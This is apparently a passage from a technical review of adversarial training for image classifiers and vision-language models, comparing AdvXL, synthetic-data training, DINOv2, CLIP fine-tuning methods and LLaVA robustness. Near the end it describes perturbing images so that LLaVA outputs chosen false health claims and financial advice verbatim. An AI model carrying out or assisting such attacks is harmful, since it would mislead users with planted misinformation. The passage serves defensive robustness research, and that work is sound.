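| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
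| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The paper lists compute in units of 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, where a GFLOP is a billion FLOPs. Its figures are useful for comparing runs but are too low in absolute terms.

On ImageNet-1K alone, enlarging the network beyond ViT-L helped little. ViT-H used more than three times the compute of ViT-L, but its robust accuracy was only 0.2 points higher. Adding ImageNet-21K widened the gap to 2.2 points, even though ViT-H was then pre-trained on smaller images than ViT-L. A large network evidently needs a large dataset to justify its compute. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law for CIFAR-10, the two should likewise grow together.

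Two of the runs used nearly the same compute. ViT-H on ImageNet-21K took 8.1 units and reached 60.5%, while ViT-L on LAION-400M took 8.8 units and reached 62.2%. At that point in the series, training a smaller network for longer on more images worked better, although LAION-400M's captions are much noisier than ImageNet-21K's labels.

The more robust architecture also depended on scale. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K, with 54.2% robust accuracy against 52.5%, but with LAION-400M added, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. Much of the literature consists of architecture rankings on ImageNet-1K, which may therefore be a poor guide for larger runs.

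Swin, the best architecture on ImageNet-1K, was not tested with AdvXL because it doesn't work with small images. Swin compares patches within 7-by-7 windows, but a 112-pixel input leaves only a 3-by-3 grid in its last layers. AdvXL's savings therefore depend on using an architecture that works with small inputs.

### The two record networks

For the final comparison, the researchers added the short stage at 336 pixels and tested with AutoAttack on 5,000 images. They also tested against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 2 and $\ell_1$ attacks with a budget of 75, though AdvXL trains only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Here are their two networks beside some earlier ones, all with figures from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*:

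| Network | Compute | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Liu and colleagues | 2.4 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 1.8 | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same network tested at 320 pixels | 1.8 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-H/14, AdvXL | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
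| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Roughly a third of the 11.4-point rise in $\ell_\infty$ robustness comes from higher clean accuracy, and the other two thirds from keeping a larger share of correct answers under attack. Swin-L keeps about 75.5% of its correct answers, while ViT-g/14 keeps 84.6%. If ViT-g/14 had kept the same share as Swin-L, its higher clean accuracy would have given it a robust accuracy of 63.3%.

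The clean accuracy of 83.9% is in the range of a good ordinary network trained on ImageNet-1K. The best ordinary networks trained with extra data score several points higher, and they are the fairer comparison for a network trained on a billion images.

Robustness to the other two kinds of attack rose even more, by 14.2 points for $\ell_2$ and 12.9 for $\ell_1$. Image size may explain part of these gains. Singh and colleagues' network gained 9.2 points against $\ell_2$ attacks and 11.6 against $\ell_1$ attacks just from being tested at 320 pixels instead of 224. A larger image has more values, so a fixed $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ budget allows less change to each one when spread evenly. An $\ell_2$ budget of 2 allows an even change of about 1.3 levels per value at 224 pixels and 0.9 at 336. The $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each value separately, so it allows the same change per value at any image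 size.

The gains of 14.2 and 12.9 points are nevertheless fair, because AdvXL measures them from the 320-pixel result. Comparing ViT-g/14 with a network tested at 224 pixels, such as Swin-B, would exaggerate the gain. An $\ell_1$ accuracy of 46.7% still means that the network fails on more than half of images when an attacker changes a few pixels drastically.

### How much compute did it take?

ViT-g/14 took about 12 times as much compute as Swin-L, assuming Swin-L trained for 300 epochs. If it trained for 100, the ratio would be about 36.

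The researchers also estimate that training on 5.12 billion samples with strong attacks, at full resolution and without shortcuts, would have taken about 20 times the compute of their own run, or 250 times that of Swin-L. Their listed figures give 20 only if "full resolution" means 336 pixels throughout. At 224 pixels, the size that most of the earlier networks used, the figures give about 9 times their run and 100 times Swin-L. Few laboratories would have paid for either. AdvXL itself was also expensive, since *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* puts training at this scale at thousands of GPU-days or TPU-days. Google and the Center for AI Safety donated computing to the university team.

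The compute column in the paper has a flaw that affects any comparison with other work. It lists 2.4 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs for Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B. The usual published count for a forward pass through that network is 15.4 billion operations, and

$$15.4 \text{ billion} \times 384 \text{ million samples} \times 4 \text{ passes} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{10} \text{ GFLOPs}$$

The column therefore appears to include only forward passes. In the 15.4 billion figure, a multiplication and its addition also count as one operation, as in PyTorch's figure for ResNet-50. Correcting for both makes the totals about five times larger but barely changes the ratios between runs, because the same omissions affect all of them.

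With that correction, training the billion-parameter ViT-g/14 on a billion web images took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is only about twice the 1.4 × 10²¹ or so that Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives for their best CIFAR-10 network, a record attempt on 32-pixel images in ten classes. The difference is so small largely because AdvXL used small images and short attacks.

A second slip concerns size. The paper lists ViT-H/14 with 304 million parameters, but that is the count that *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) gives for ViT-Large. The compute column points to a larger number. ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 had identical training schedules, so their compute should be roughly in proportion to their parameters:

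$$1{,}013 \text{ million} \times \frac{39.6}{63.4} \approx 633 \text{ million}$$

That agrees with the standard size of ViT-H, which is 632 million parameters. The error matters to anyone studying the effect of network size, because it makes ViT-g look 3.3 times as large as ViT-H when it is only 1.6 times as large.

### How much of the gain comes from the data?

Robustness rose from 54.9% to 68.2% between the two ViT-H/14 runs. The second run used a thousand times more data, but it also processed 20 times as many samples and learned from captions as well as labels. We can't tell from these two runs how much each change contributed.

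Only one pair of runs differs solely in training data. When ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K, for the same number of samples, robust accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. This gain took no extra compute, though it may seem disappointing for ten times as many images, whereas tripling the compute by moving from ViT-L to ViT-H on ImageNet-1K had brought almost no improvement. Most of the added images belong to classes outside the test, so they could help only by improving the network's general features.

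Tripling the number of samples on ImageNet-21K added another 2.2 points. The AdvXL researchers mention that training ViT-L/16 for longer on ImageNet-1K brought diminishing gains, but they give no figures. If they are right, the extra data helped mainly by making longer training worthwhile.

Two further experiments would together have shown whether the variety of the images or the length of training mattered more, although neither would be a sensible way to train a network. The first would train ViT-H/14 on ImageNet-1K for 5.12 billion samples, showing each image 4,000 times. It would probably have overfitted badly, since Liu and colleagues call overfitting a severe problem in adversarial training even at ordinary lengths. The second would train ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B for only 256 million samples, covering a fifth of the dataset once.

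DataComp-1B differs from LAION-400M in quality as well as size. Gadre and colleagues filtered it to produce better CLIP models, and it does so more reliably than the noisier LAION-400M. In AdvXL's table, the move from LAION-400M to DataComp-1B comes with a larger network and twice as many samples, so the benefit of cleaner data can't be separated from the effects of the other two changes. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found that image quality affected both how much extra images helped and the best achievable performance. A billion badly filtered images might have given a much weaker result.

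### Is there a limit in sight?

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports no "observed saturation point", even with 20 times as many samples. The claim is accurate for the paper's runs, but they could hardly have shown saturation because they include only one training length for DataComp-1B, and a single point can't show whether a curve is rising or levelling off.

The comparison between ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 comes closest to testing further scaling, since the two networks share a dataset, a schedule and a set of attacks. ViT-g/14 used 1.6 times the compute and had 1.2 points higher robust accuracy, with no change in clean accuracy.

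Whether 1.2 points is a small gain for the added compute depends on the comparison. At that rate, ten times the compute would add about 6 points. The gain from Swin-L to ViT-g/14 came at nearly twice that rate, but the architecture and training recipe also changed. On CIFAR-10, a tenfold increase in compute adds only about 2 points. The numbers are too noisy for a forecast because each accuracy was measured on 5,000 test images and has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The true gain from the larger network could be close to zero or more than 2 points.

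Returns had not vanished at this scale, but making the network larger without adding data gave a small gain at best. Establishing a real scaling law would require runs of several lengths and model sizes on DataComp-1B, which would take many times as much compute as AdvXL.

Every figure comes from a network fine-tuned and then tested on ImageNet-1K, mainly against attacks of 4/255. The results show that web images make a better starting point for a robust ImageNet classifier, but not that the network is robust on the far wider range of pictures in DataComp-1B, which includes many things outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

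Thirty-five epochs of ImageNet fine-tuning could easily help a network on ImageNet while making it worse elsewhere. This matters because the researchers hope that adversarially trained networks will come to rival general-purpose models like CLIP, which have to classify pictures into categories that were not labels in their training. A later project, Double Visual Defense, applied adversarial training on web data to vision-language models, which are normally tested on such categories.

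### Synthetic images on ImageNet

Generated images can also enlarge the training set. They had helped set the CIFAR-10 records, but earlier attempts on ImageNet had brought only limited gains. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues report 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K under AutoAttack, slightly above AdvXL's 71.0%. They attribute the result to both the synthetic data and larger networks.

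Besides adding the images, Wu and colleagues had to change the training strategy to control what they call loss oscillation, in which the loss swings up and down instead of settling. The oscillation led to overfitting on the attacked training images. The large supply of new images evidently didn't prevent this, even though overfitting usually comes from having too few.

The lead over AdvXL is half a point, which is less than the standard error if both used the usual 5,000 test images, so the two results can reasonably be called a tie. Two rather different sources of data led to almost the same robustness. A billion photographs from the web may not be necessary if a generator can supply suitable images, although the cost of synthetic data should include training the generator and producing the images.

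There is some reason to distrust records that rely on synthetic data. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared image features and found that synthetic training images were significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images were. The test images that gained most in robustness also had the closest synthetic matches. In one experiment, training on the 1% or so of synthetic images most like the test set gave robustness comparable to training on all of them.

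Pan and colleagues conclude that models effectively train on near-duplicates of test images and that benchmarks may overstate the models' robustness on new pictures. The similarity can arise without any leak, because a generator that has learned the training distribution well will, over millions of attempts, produce something close to almost any picture from that distribution, including those in the test set. Adding more real photographs would have the same effect to some extent. Nobody could have picked out the useful 1% without looking at the test images, so the experiment doesn't show how to get the same robustness with less compute.

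It does suggest that part of the benefit depends on the kind of picture being tested. Synthetic data may help most with pictures that closely resemble the generator's output, and much less with pictures from elsewhere. Testing Wu and colleagues' network on photographs from a different source would show how much of the 71.54% depends on that resemblance.

### Who holds the record?

Neither of the two results above 70% appears in the list of ImageNet models that Croce and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software. The top model on that list, at 59.68%, is a Swin-L trained with MIMIR, which uses pre-training on partly masked images. Liu and colleagues' Swin-L follows at 59.56%, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 tested.

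*VanillaBench* ranks MeanSparse first with 62.1%, but RobustBench lists the same network at 58.92%, below the plain Swin-L. An attack designed for this defence probably broke about 3% more of the images, and RobustBench lists the lower figure when that happens. If so, MeanSparse made Swin-L harder for AutoAttack to fool without making it more robust, and the best result from ImageNet-1K alone is just under 60%.

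The absence of AdvXL and Wu and colleagues' network is weak evidence about their quality. RobustBench adds a model only when somebody submits it, and the website's leaderboard has a few models that the software doesn't include. The list may also be out of date. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the code as last changed on 31 March of that year, more than six months before Wu and colleagues published.

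The top leaderboard entry is at 59.7%, while the highest published claim is 71.54%. For now, AdvXL's 71.0% is easier to trust than the 71.54%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* came with the weights of both record AdvXL networks and the scripts for running AutoAttack on them, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test or try a stronger attack. The networks are also standard vision transformers trained with ordinary PGD, with no added component like MeanSparse's that might interfere with an attack without making the network more robust.

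## Do very large datasets give robustness without adversarial training?

White-box tests suggest that ordinary training on very large datasets is not enough to make networks robust to adversarial perturbations. These datasets include blurred, badly lit and oddly framed pictures, and networks trained on them do handle such pictures better, but adversarial perturbations are a different kind of change. AdvXL used adversarial training on a billion images, and the extra computation for the attacks would be unnecessary if ordinary training on that much data made networks robust.

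### Thirty-six models and six kinds of change

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Marco Zimmerli and three colleagues at ETH Zurich compared 36 image models, all with ordinary training, on datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on six kinds of changed picture:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a translucent pattern of circles over the picture
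- a translucent pattern of nested polygons
- the main object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs
- ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes

Attack success is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged it within each kind of change and then over all six. With $D$ for the number of training images and $N$ for the number of parameters, two separate fits gave

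$$\text{attack success} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} D, \qquad \text{attack success} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} N$$

in percentage points. Ten times the data goes with a fall of about 3.2 points, and ten times the model size with a fall of about 13.4.

These two effects overlap, because people tend to train larger models on larger datasets. The correlation between the two sizes in this sample is 0.59. A fit that includes both gives

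$$\text{attack success} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10} D - 12.53 \log_{10} N$$

At a fixed model size, ten times the data adds only half a point. The other 2.7 points in the first fit came from the larger models that usually accompany larger datasets. The joint fit predicts an improvement of about 2 points over the whole range of dataset sizes, compared with 27 points over the range of model sizes.

Half a point is probably too low, though, because the datasets also differ in quality. At the same dataset size, attacks succeeded almost 7 points more often against models trained on web-crawled images than against the others. Many of the largest datasets are web-crawled, so a fit that ignores quality makes extra data look less useful than it is. The closest to a controlled comparison is a pair of CLIP models of the same size, trained on data selected in the same way. Going from 400 million to 2.5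 billion images lowered attack success from 27.1% to 24.3%, or about 3.5 points for every tenfold increase. This is only one pair, but it suggests that more data of the same kind helps.

The best results came from DINOv2, a family of Meta models trained without labels on 142 million curated images. Its largest version had the lowest attack success, at 10.3%. SigLIP 2 trained on about 155 times as many images but did not quite match it. The two models are almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Their training methods also differ, so curation may not be the only cause, but Zimmerli and colleagues found that the training method made little difference on average.

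Curation can also leave gaps in a dataset. One CLIP model in the study was trained on two billion strictly filtered image-text pairs. It resisted colour changes better than the two models above, but attacks with the most opaque circles succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the model trained on 400 million images. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

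### White-box tests of the same kind of model

None of the six tests used gradients or limited the size of the change. The circles and polygons are immediately visible but leave the object recognisable, and six people shown the hardest polygon pattern still got over 93% of the pictures right. The changes were fixed in advance or random, whereas a white-box attack searches for the worst change to each image, which random trials can easily miss. Zimmerli and colleagues call for gradient-based tests to see whether their trends hold.

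Very large datasets don't make DINOv2 robust without adversarial training. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) tests the whole DINOv2 family against 30-step PGD, and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a small CLIP model against 20-step PGD. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | Parameters | Training images | Budget | Clean | Attacked |
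|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 142 million | 8/255 | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2-B | 87 million | 142 million | 8/255 | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 million | 142 million | 8/255 | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| DINOv2-G | 1.14 billion | 142 million | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 400 million | 1/255 | 59.1% | 1.5% |

DINOv2-G, the most robust of the 36 models in the black-box study, loses over 99% of its correct answers here. It is 50 times as large as DINOv2-S and scores 0.3 points higher than that model.

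The budget of 8/255 is twice the usual one, but Pulfer and colleagues also required a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40 decibels, a standard measure of how closely two images match. This limits the root-mean-square change to

$$\frac{255}{10^{40/20}} = 2.55 \text{ levels}$$

An attack that uses the full usual budget changes every value by 4 levels. In this test, some individual values could change by more than that, but the overall change was smaller.

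DINOv2 also fails within the usual limit. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested it with a budget of 3/255 on a different task, finding photographs of the same Oxford landmark. Each of three attacks reduced the average precision of the small, base and large versions to below 1.6%, compared with about 89% for the large version on clean images.

CLIP lost nearly all its accuracy at a quarter of the usual attack budget. It did better on some easier tests, keeping 38.5% accuracy on STL-10, which has only ten classes, but its average over 15 datasets fell from 64.9% to 7.2%. Dong and colleagues also tested adversarially fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model, which scored between 30% and 49% on ImageNet under the same attack.

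A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In a quick experiment, *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) compared ordinary CLIP with an adversarially trained transformer from RobustBench. CLIP did better against one-step FGSM, but a longer attack changed its answers too.

*Beyond Classification* (2025) found that DINOv2 coped well with flipping, blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, but that plain PGD ruined its performance. The likely reason is that cameras and websites routinely blur and compress pictures, while an adversarial perturbation is a specific pattern that almost never arises by accident, so adding photographs does little to train the network to ignore it. Carmon and colleagues' extra CIFAR-10 images likewise gave no robustness without adversarial training.

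The weights of CLIP and DINOv2 are public, and many companies build their own systems on such models. Pulfer and colleagues point out that an attacker can compute a perturbation on the public model and use it against the system built on top. This weakens the objection, made for CLIP in *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness*, that real attackers seldom have a model's weights. The same paper adds that CLIP resists attacks computed on other models.

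### Does adversarial training help with natural changes?

Adversarial training might help models handle new cameras, styles or weather, even if large datasets don't protect them against attacks. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this with 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

They first had to separate robustness from accuracy, because a network that does better on the standard test set usually does better on new photographs too. From ordinary networks they fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the standard one. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

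$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

A network can score well on this measure by doing poorly on the standard set. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, which is how much the special training changes a network's accuracy on the new set. A useful method should raise both measures.

Adversarial training mostly failed this test. On ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, robustness to attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness (−0.05). The adversarially trained networks did better on video, where each network was scored on its worst answer among neighbouring, nearly identical frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had negative relative robustness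 (−8.5 and −0.7 points), so an ordinary ResNet-50 was still more accurate on both.

The clearest exception was ImageNet-R, where a feature-denoising network trained with PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

More training data was the only thing that helped across several natural changes, and the gains were small. In the best case, a network trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of 8.6, but another network trained on the same images gained nothing. The data also had to differ in some way, because training on random subsets of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

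Liu and colleagues later ran similar tests with better networks. Besides the gains on drawings and the losses on unusual photographs described earlier, their results allow a comparison with extra data. These are for ConvNeXt-L, with ordinary training on ImageNet-1K, adversarial training, and ordinary training after pre-training on ImageNet-21K:

| Test set | Ordinary | Adversarial | Ordinary, more data |
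|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | 74.2 | 66.2 | 77.1 |
| Unusual positions and settings | 27.1 | 17.7 | 30.6 |
| Difficult viewpoints | 22.0 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| Noise, blur and weather (ImageNet-C) | 55.4 | 40.7 | 63.7 |
| Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | 53.5 | 59.4 | 64.2 |
| Sketches | 40.1 | 45.1 | 49.9 |
| Photographs with altered texture | 23.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent, except on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and higher is better. Adversarial training also lowered scores on new photographs, difficult viewpoints and ImageNet-C. Ordinary training with about ten times as many images raised scores on every test, and it beat adversarial training even on art and sketches.

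The results for transformers on weather effects and image damage are less clear. Adversarial training raised ViT-B's score on ImageNet-C from 34.3 to 36.6. But the standard ViT-B used for comparison was poorly trained, and pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised the score to 57.5.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) offers one explanation for the losses. It studies linear regression with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which tend to appear with it, as grass does with cows. Training against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ attacks made the model rely more on the spurious features.

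An $\ell_2$ attacker can shift a linear prediction by ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, and the model can reduce that length by spreading its weight over every informative feature, including the spurious ones. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker's shift depends instead on the sum of the absolute weights, and keeping that sum small favours the features with the largest scale. $\ell_\infty$ training, the kind used on ImageNet, therefore encourages reliance on spurious features only when they have a larger scale than the core ones. A model that relies on spurious features does badly when their association with the label breaks, as in a photo of a cow on a beach. This could explain the ImageNet losses, but nobody has shown that it accounts for ConvNeXt-L's results.

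### Familiar and unfamiliar distortions

Models trained on web data may be more robust partly because they have already seen the test distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures in LAION-400M that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital distortions. This casts doubt on Zimmerli and colleagues' assumption that such distortions are mostly absent from training data, at least for the web-scale models in their study.

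Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. One large transformer, pre-trained on LAION's two billion image-text pairs, classified 99.8% of undistorted images correctly when choosing among 16 broad classes. Its accuracy fell to 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the images with stickers. Fine-tuning on these exact distortions raised its accuracy to 80.6% and 67.4%, respectively.

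Familiarity is only part of the explanation, because web-scale training evidently also gives models some ability to handle visible changes that were absent from their training data. On these new distortions, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

Zimmerli and colleagues found limits to what a network learns from training directly on a distortion. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s with polygon patterns overlaid on half of the training images. The patterns were ready-made, so the training needed no attack steps. The networks coped with polygons of other shapes, numbers and opacities, but not with new colour schemes.

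Larger and better datasets are therefore a safer way to handle new cameras, weather and most changes of style than adversarial training, which often makes performance under these changes worse. But ordinary networks had almost no resistance to small worst-case perturbations at any size tested, so robustness to them still requires adversarial training or another dedicated defence. Ordinary training on a large dataset can still make later adversarial training more effective, as it did for Jeddi and colleagues' ResNet-50.

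## Do the costs and benefits carry over to vision-language and language models?

Adversarial training also makes vision-language models, which handle images and text together, far more robust. In the largest such experiment, researchers attacked a model throughout its pre-training on a billion images. This took several hundred times as much compute as a short adversarial fine-tuning of a finished model. For language models, researchers have mostly used short fine-tuning. Each attack on text takes many more passes through the model than an attack on an image, but adversarial training can need so few attacks that it uses well below 1% of the pre-training compute.

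### Adversarial pre-training of CLIP

In zero-shot classification with CLIP, a user describes each class in words, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description that best fits the picture. AdvXL ended with fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels, so its results don't show whether adversarial training on web data also makes zero-shot classification robust.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, dropped the ImageNet stage and trained on DataComp-1B throughout. They expanded AdvXL's two-stage recipe to three stages, with larger images and more attack steps each time:

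| Stage | Image size | Attack | Budget | Samples | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | PGD-2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
| 2 | 224 pixels | PGD-3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336 pixels | PGD-4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% |

The last column is an estimate that applies the K + 1 rule to the number of image patches in each stage. As in AdvXL, the network learns to match attacked images to their captions. Half the captions came from the web and half were synthetic. The text encoder was first trained the ordinary way on the same schedule, then frozen.

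The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI processors. By the K + 1 rule, the attacks raised the compute to about 3.5 times that of ordinary training on the same images, or 4.5 times if we include the ordinary run that produced the text encoder. Because the images were small, adversarially training the image encoder took only about 1.2 times the compute used for the image encoder in OpenAI's original CLIP, which was half the size and trained without attacks on 12.8 billion full-size samples.

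The resulting model, ΔCLIP, classifies 74.8% of ImageNet test images correctly without an attack and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. It keeps about 80% of its correct answers under attack, a larger share than Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, although ΔCLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels. The attack used only the two Auto-PGD parts of AutoAttack, on 1,000 images, so the full AutoAttack might lower the 60.0% slightly.

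ΔCLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images is less than two points below the 76.6% of OpenAI's CLIP, but adversarial training probably lowers accuracy by more than that, because ΔCLIP is a bigger network trained on more images. Wang and colleagues don't compare it with an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same data. Accuracy also fell much more on some kinds of image than it did on average on ImageNet. ΔCLIP got 37.8% of satellite photographs right, while three ordinary CLIP models each got over 60%. When the photographs were attacked, ΔCLIP got 5.0% right.

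### Fine-tuning a finished CLIP

Another option, which takes less compute, is to adversarially fine-tune the image encoder of a pretrained CLIP model. Standard adversarial training on class labels ruins zero-shot classification because it breaks the link between pictures and text (*Navigating the Trade-off*, 2025). Mao and colleagues' TeCoA (2023) therefore keeps text in the loss. It turns ImageNet's class names into vectors with CLIP's text encoder, then trains the image encoder so that an attacked picture's vector still matches the vector of its own class name best.

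Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out a weakness of this loss. It involves only ImageNet's class names, so fine-tuning can distort how pictures relate to every other text. Their own method, FARE, uses no text or labels at all. For each image $x$ it minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original image encoder and $\phi$ is the copy in training. The copy should give an attacked image the same list of numbers that the original gave the clean one. If this loss is small, the two encoders also nearly agree on clean images, so the new one can replace the old one inside a larger system without any retraining.

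FARE takes two epochs on ImageNet with PGD-10. That is 2.56 million samples with 11 passes each, compared with 12.8 billion samples for the original CLIP:

$$\frac{2.56 \text{ million} \times 11}{12.8 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.2\%$$

Schlarmann and colleagues give the same figure. By this count, ΔCLIP took over 500 times as much compute as FARE, though FARE requires an ordinary CLIP that has already been trained.

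Wang and colleagues tested all these models at 4/255. The last two columns of the table show average results over nine datasets other than ImageNet, including photographs of cars, pets, flowers and aircraft.

| Model | Budget in training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Others, clean | Others, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | none | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
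| FARE | 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 64.1% | 13.2% |
| ΔCLIP | 4/255, then 8/255 | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

The TeCoA model here is Schlarmann and colleagues' version, retrained with ten attack steps. Mao and colleagues' original used two steps and a perturbation budget of only 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that the newer settings work better.

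TeCoA does respectably on ImageNet, the dataset it was fine-tuned on, but on other datasets it loses more of CLIP's clean accuracy than FARE does. In Schlarmann and colleagues' own tests on 13 other datasets, ordinary CLIP averaged 73.1% on clean images, FARE 61.1% and TeCoA 54.2%. FARE's half-point lead in robust accuracy, 32.4% against 31.9%, comes from a medical dataset with only two classes, where both models do no better than guessing. Without that dataset, the two methods tie on robust accuracy.

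Outside ImageNet, ΔCLIP is more than twice as robust as either method, with almost no apparent loss of clean accuracy. The gap is widest on car models, where ΔCLIP scores 88.0% under attack and FARE 12.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes a model overfit to ImageNet's images. That is plausible, but ΔCLIP also has twice as many parameters, takes larger input images and was pre-trained on a different dataset, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial pre-training.

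One could test this by fine-tuning one copy of CLIP on ImageNet and another on varied web images. FARE needs no labels, so it could use any images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related method, AdvFLYP, which adversarially fine-tunes CLIP on image-text pairs from the web. If fine-tuning on web images closed most of the gap, few people would have reason to do adversarial pre-training.

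### Robustness in LLaVA

LLaVA answers questions about pictures by passing the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, so an attack that fools the encoder can also control what LLaVA writes. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six sentences, including false health claims and financial advice, and altered 25 photographs for each to try to make LLaVA output the sentence word for word. At budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255, the attack worked all 150 times with the ordinary encoder and never worked with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

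Wang and colleagues went further and attacked LLaVA during instruction tuning, the stage in which it learns to answer questions. They altered the images to make the model predict the wrong next word of the answer, and trained it to predict the right one. They trained one version with PGD-3 at 4/255 and another with PGD-5 at 8/255. The second took about a day and a half on 32 Nvidia A5000 GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours.

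| Image encoder | Instruction tuning | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | ordinary | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FARE | ordinary | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | ordinary | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP | attacked at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
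| ΔCLIP | attacked at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

The caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. Most of the gain over FARE comes from the encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning adds a few points at 4/255 and up to 11 at 8/255. It can't replace a robust encoder, because the same tuning on an ordinary CLIP produced what Wang and colleagues call a "completely crashed model".

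The ordinary LLaVA in this table uses smaller images than the ΔCLIP versions, which probably explains why two of them beat it on clean questions. Compared with an ordinary LLaVA that uses the same image size, the ΔCLIP version with ordinary tuning scores 0.7 points lower on these questions (75.9% against 76.6%). The one attacked at 8/255 scores 7.2 points lower, which is similar to the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

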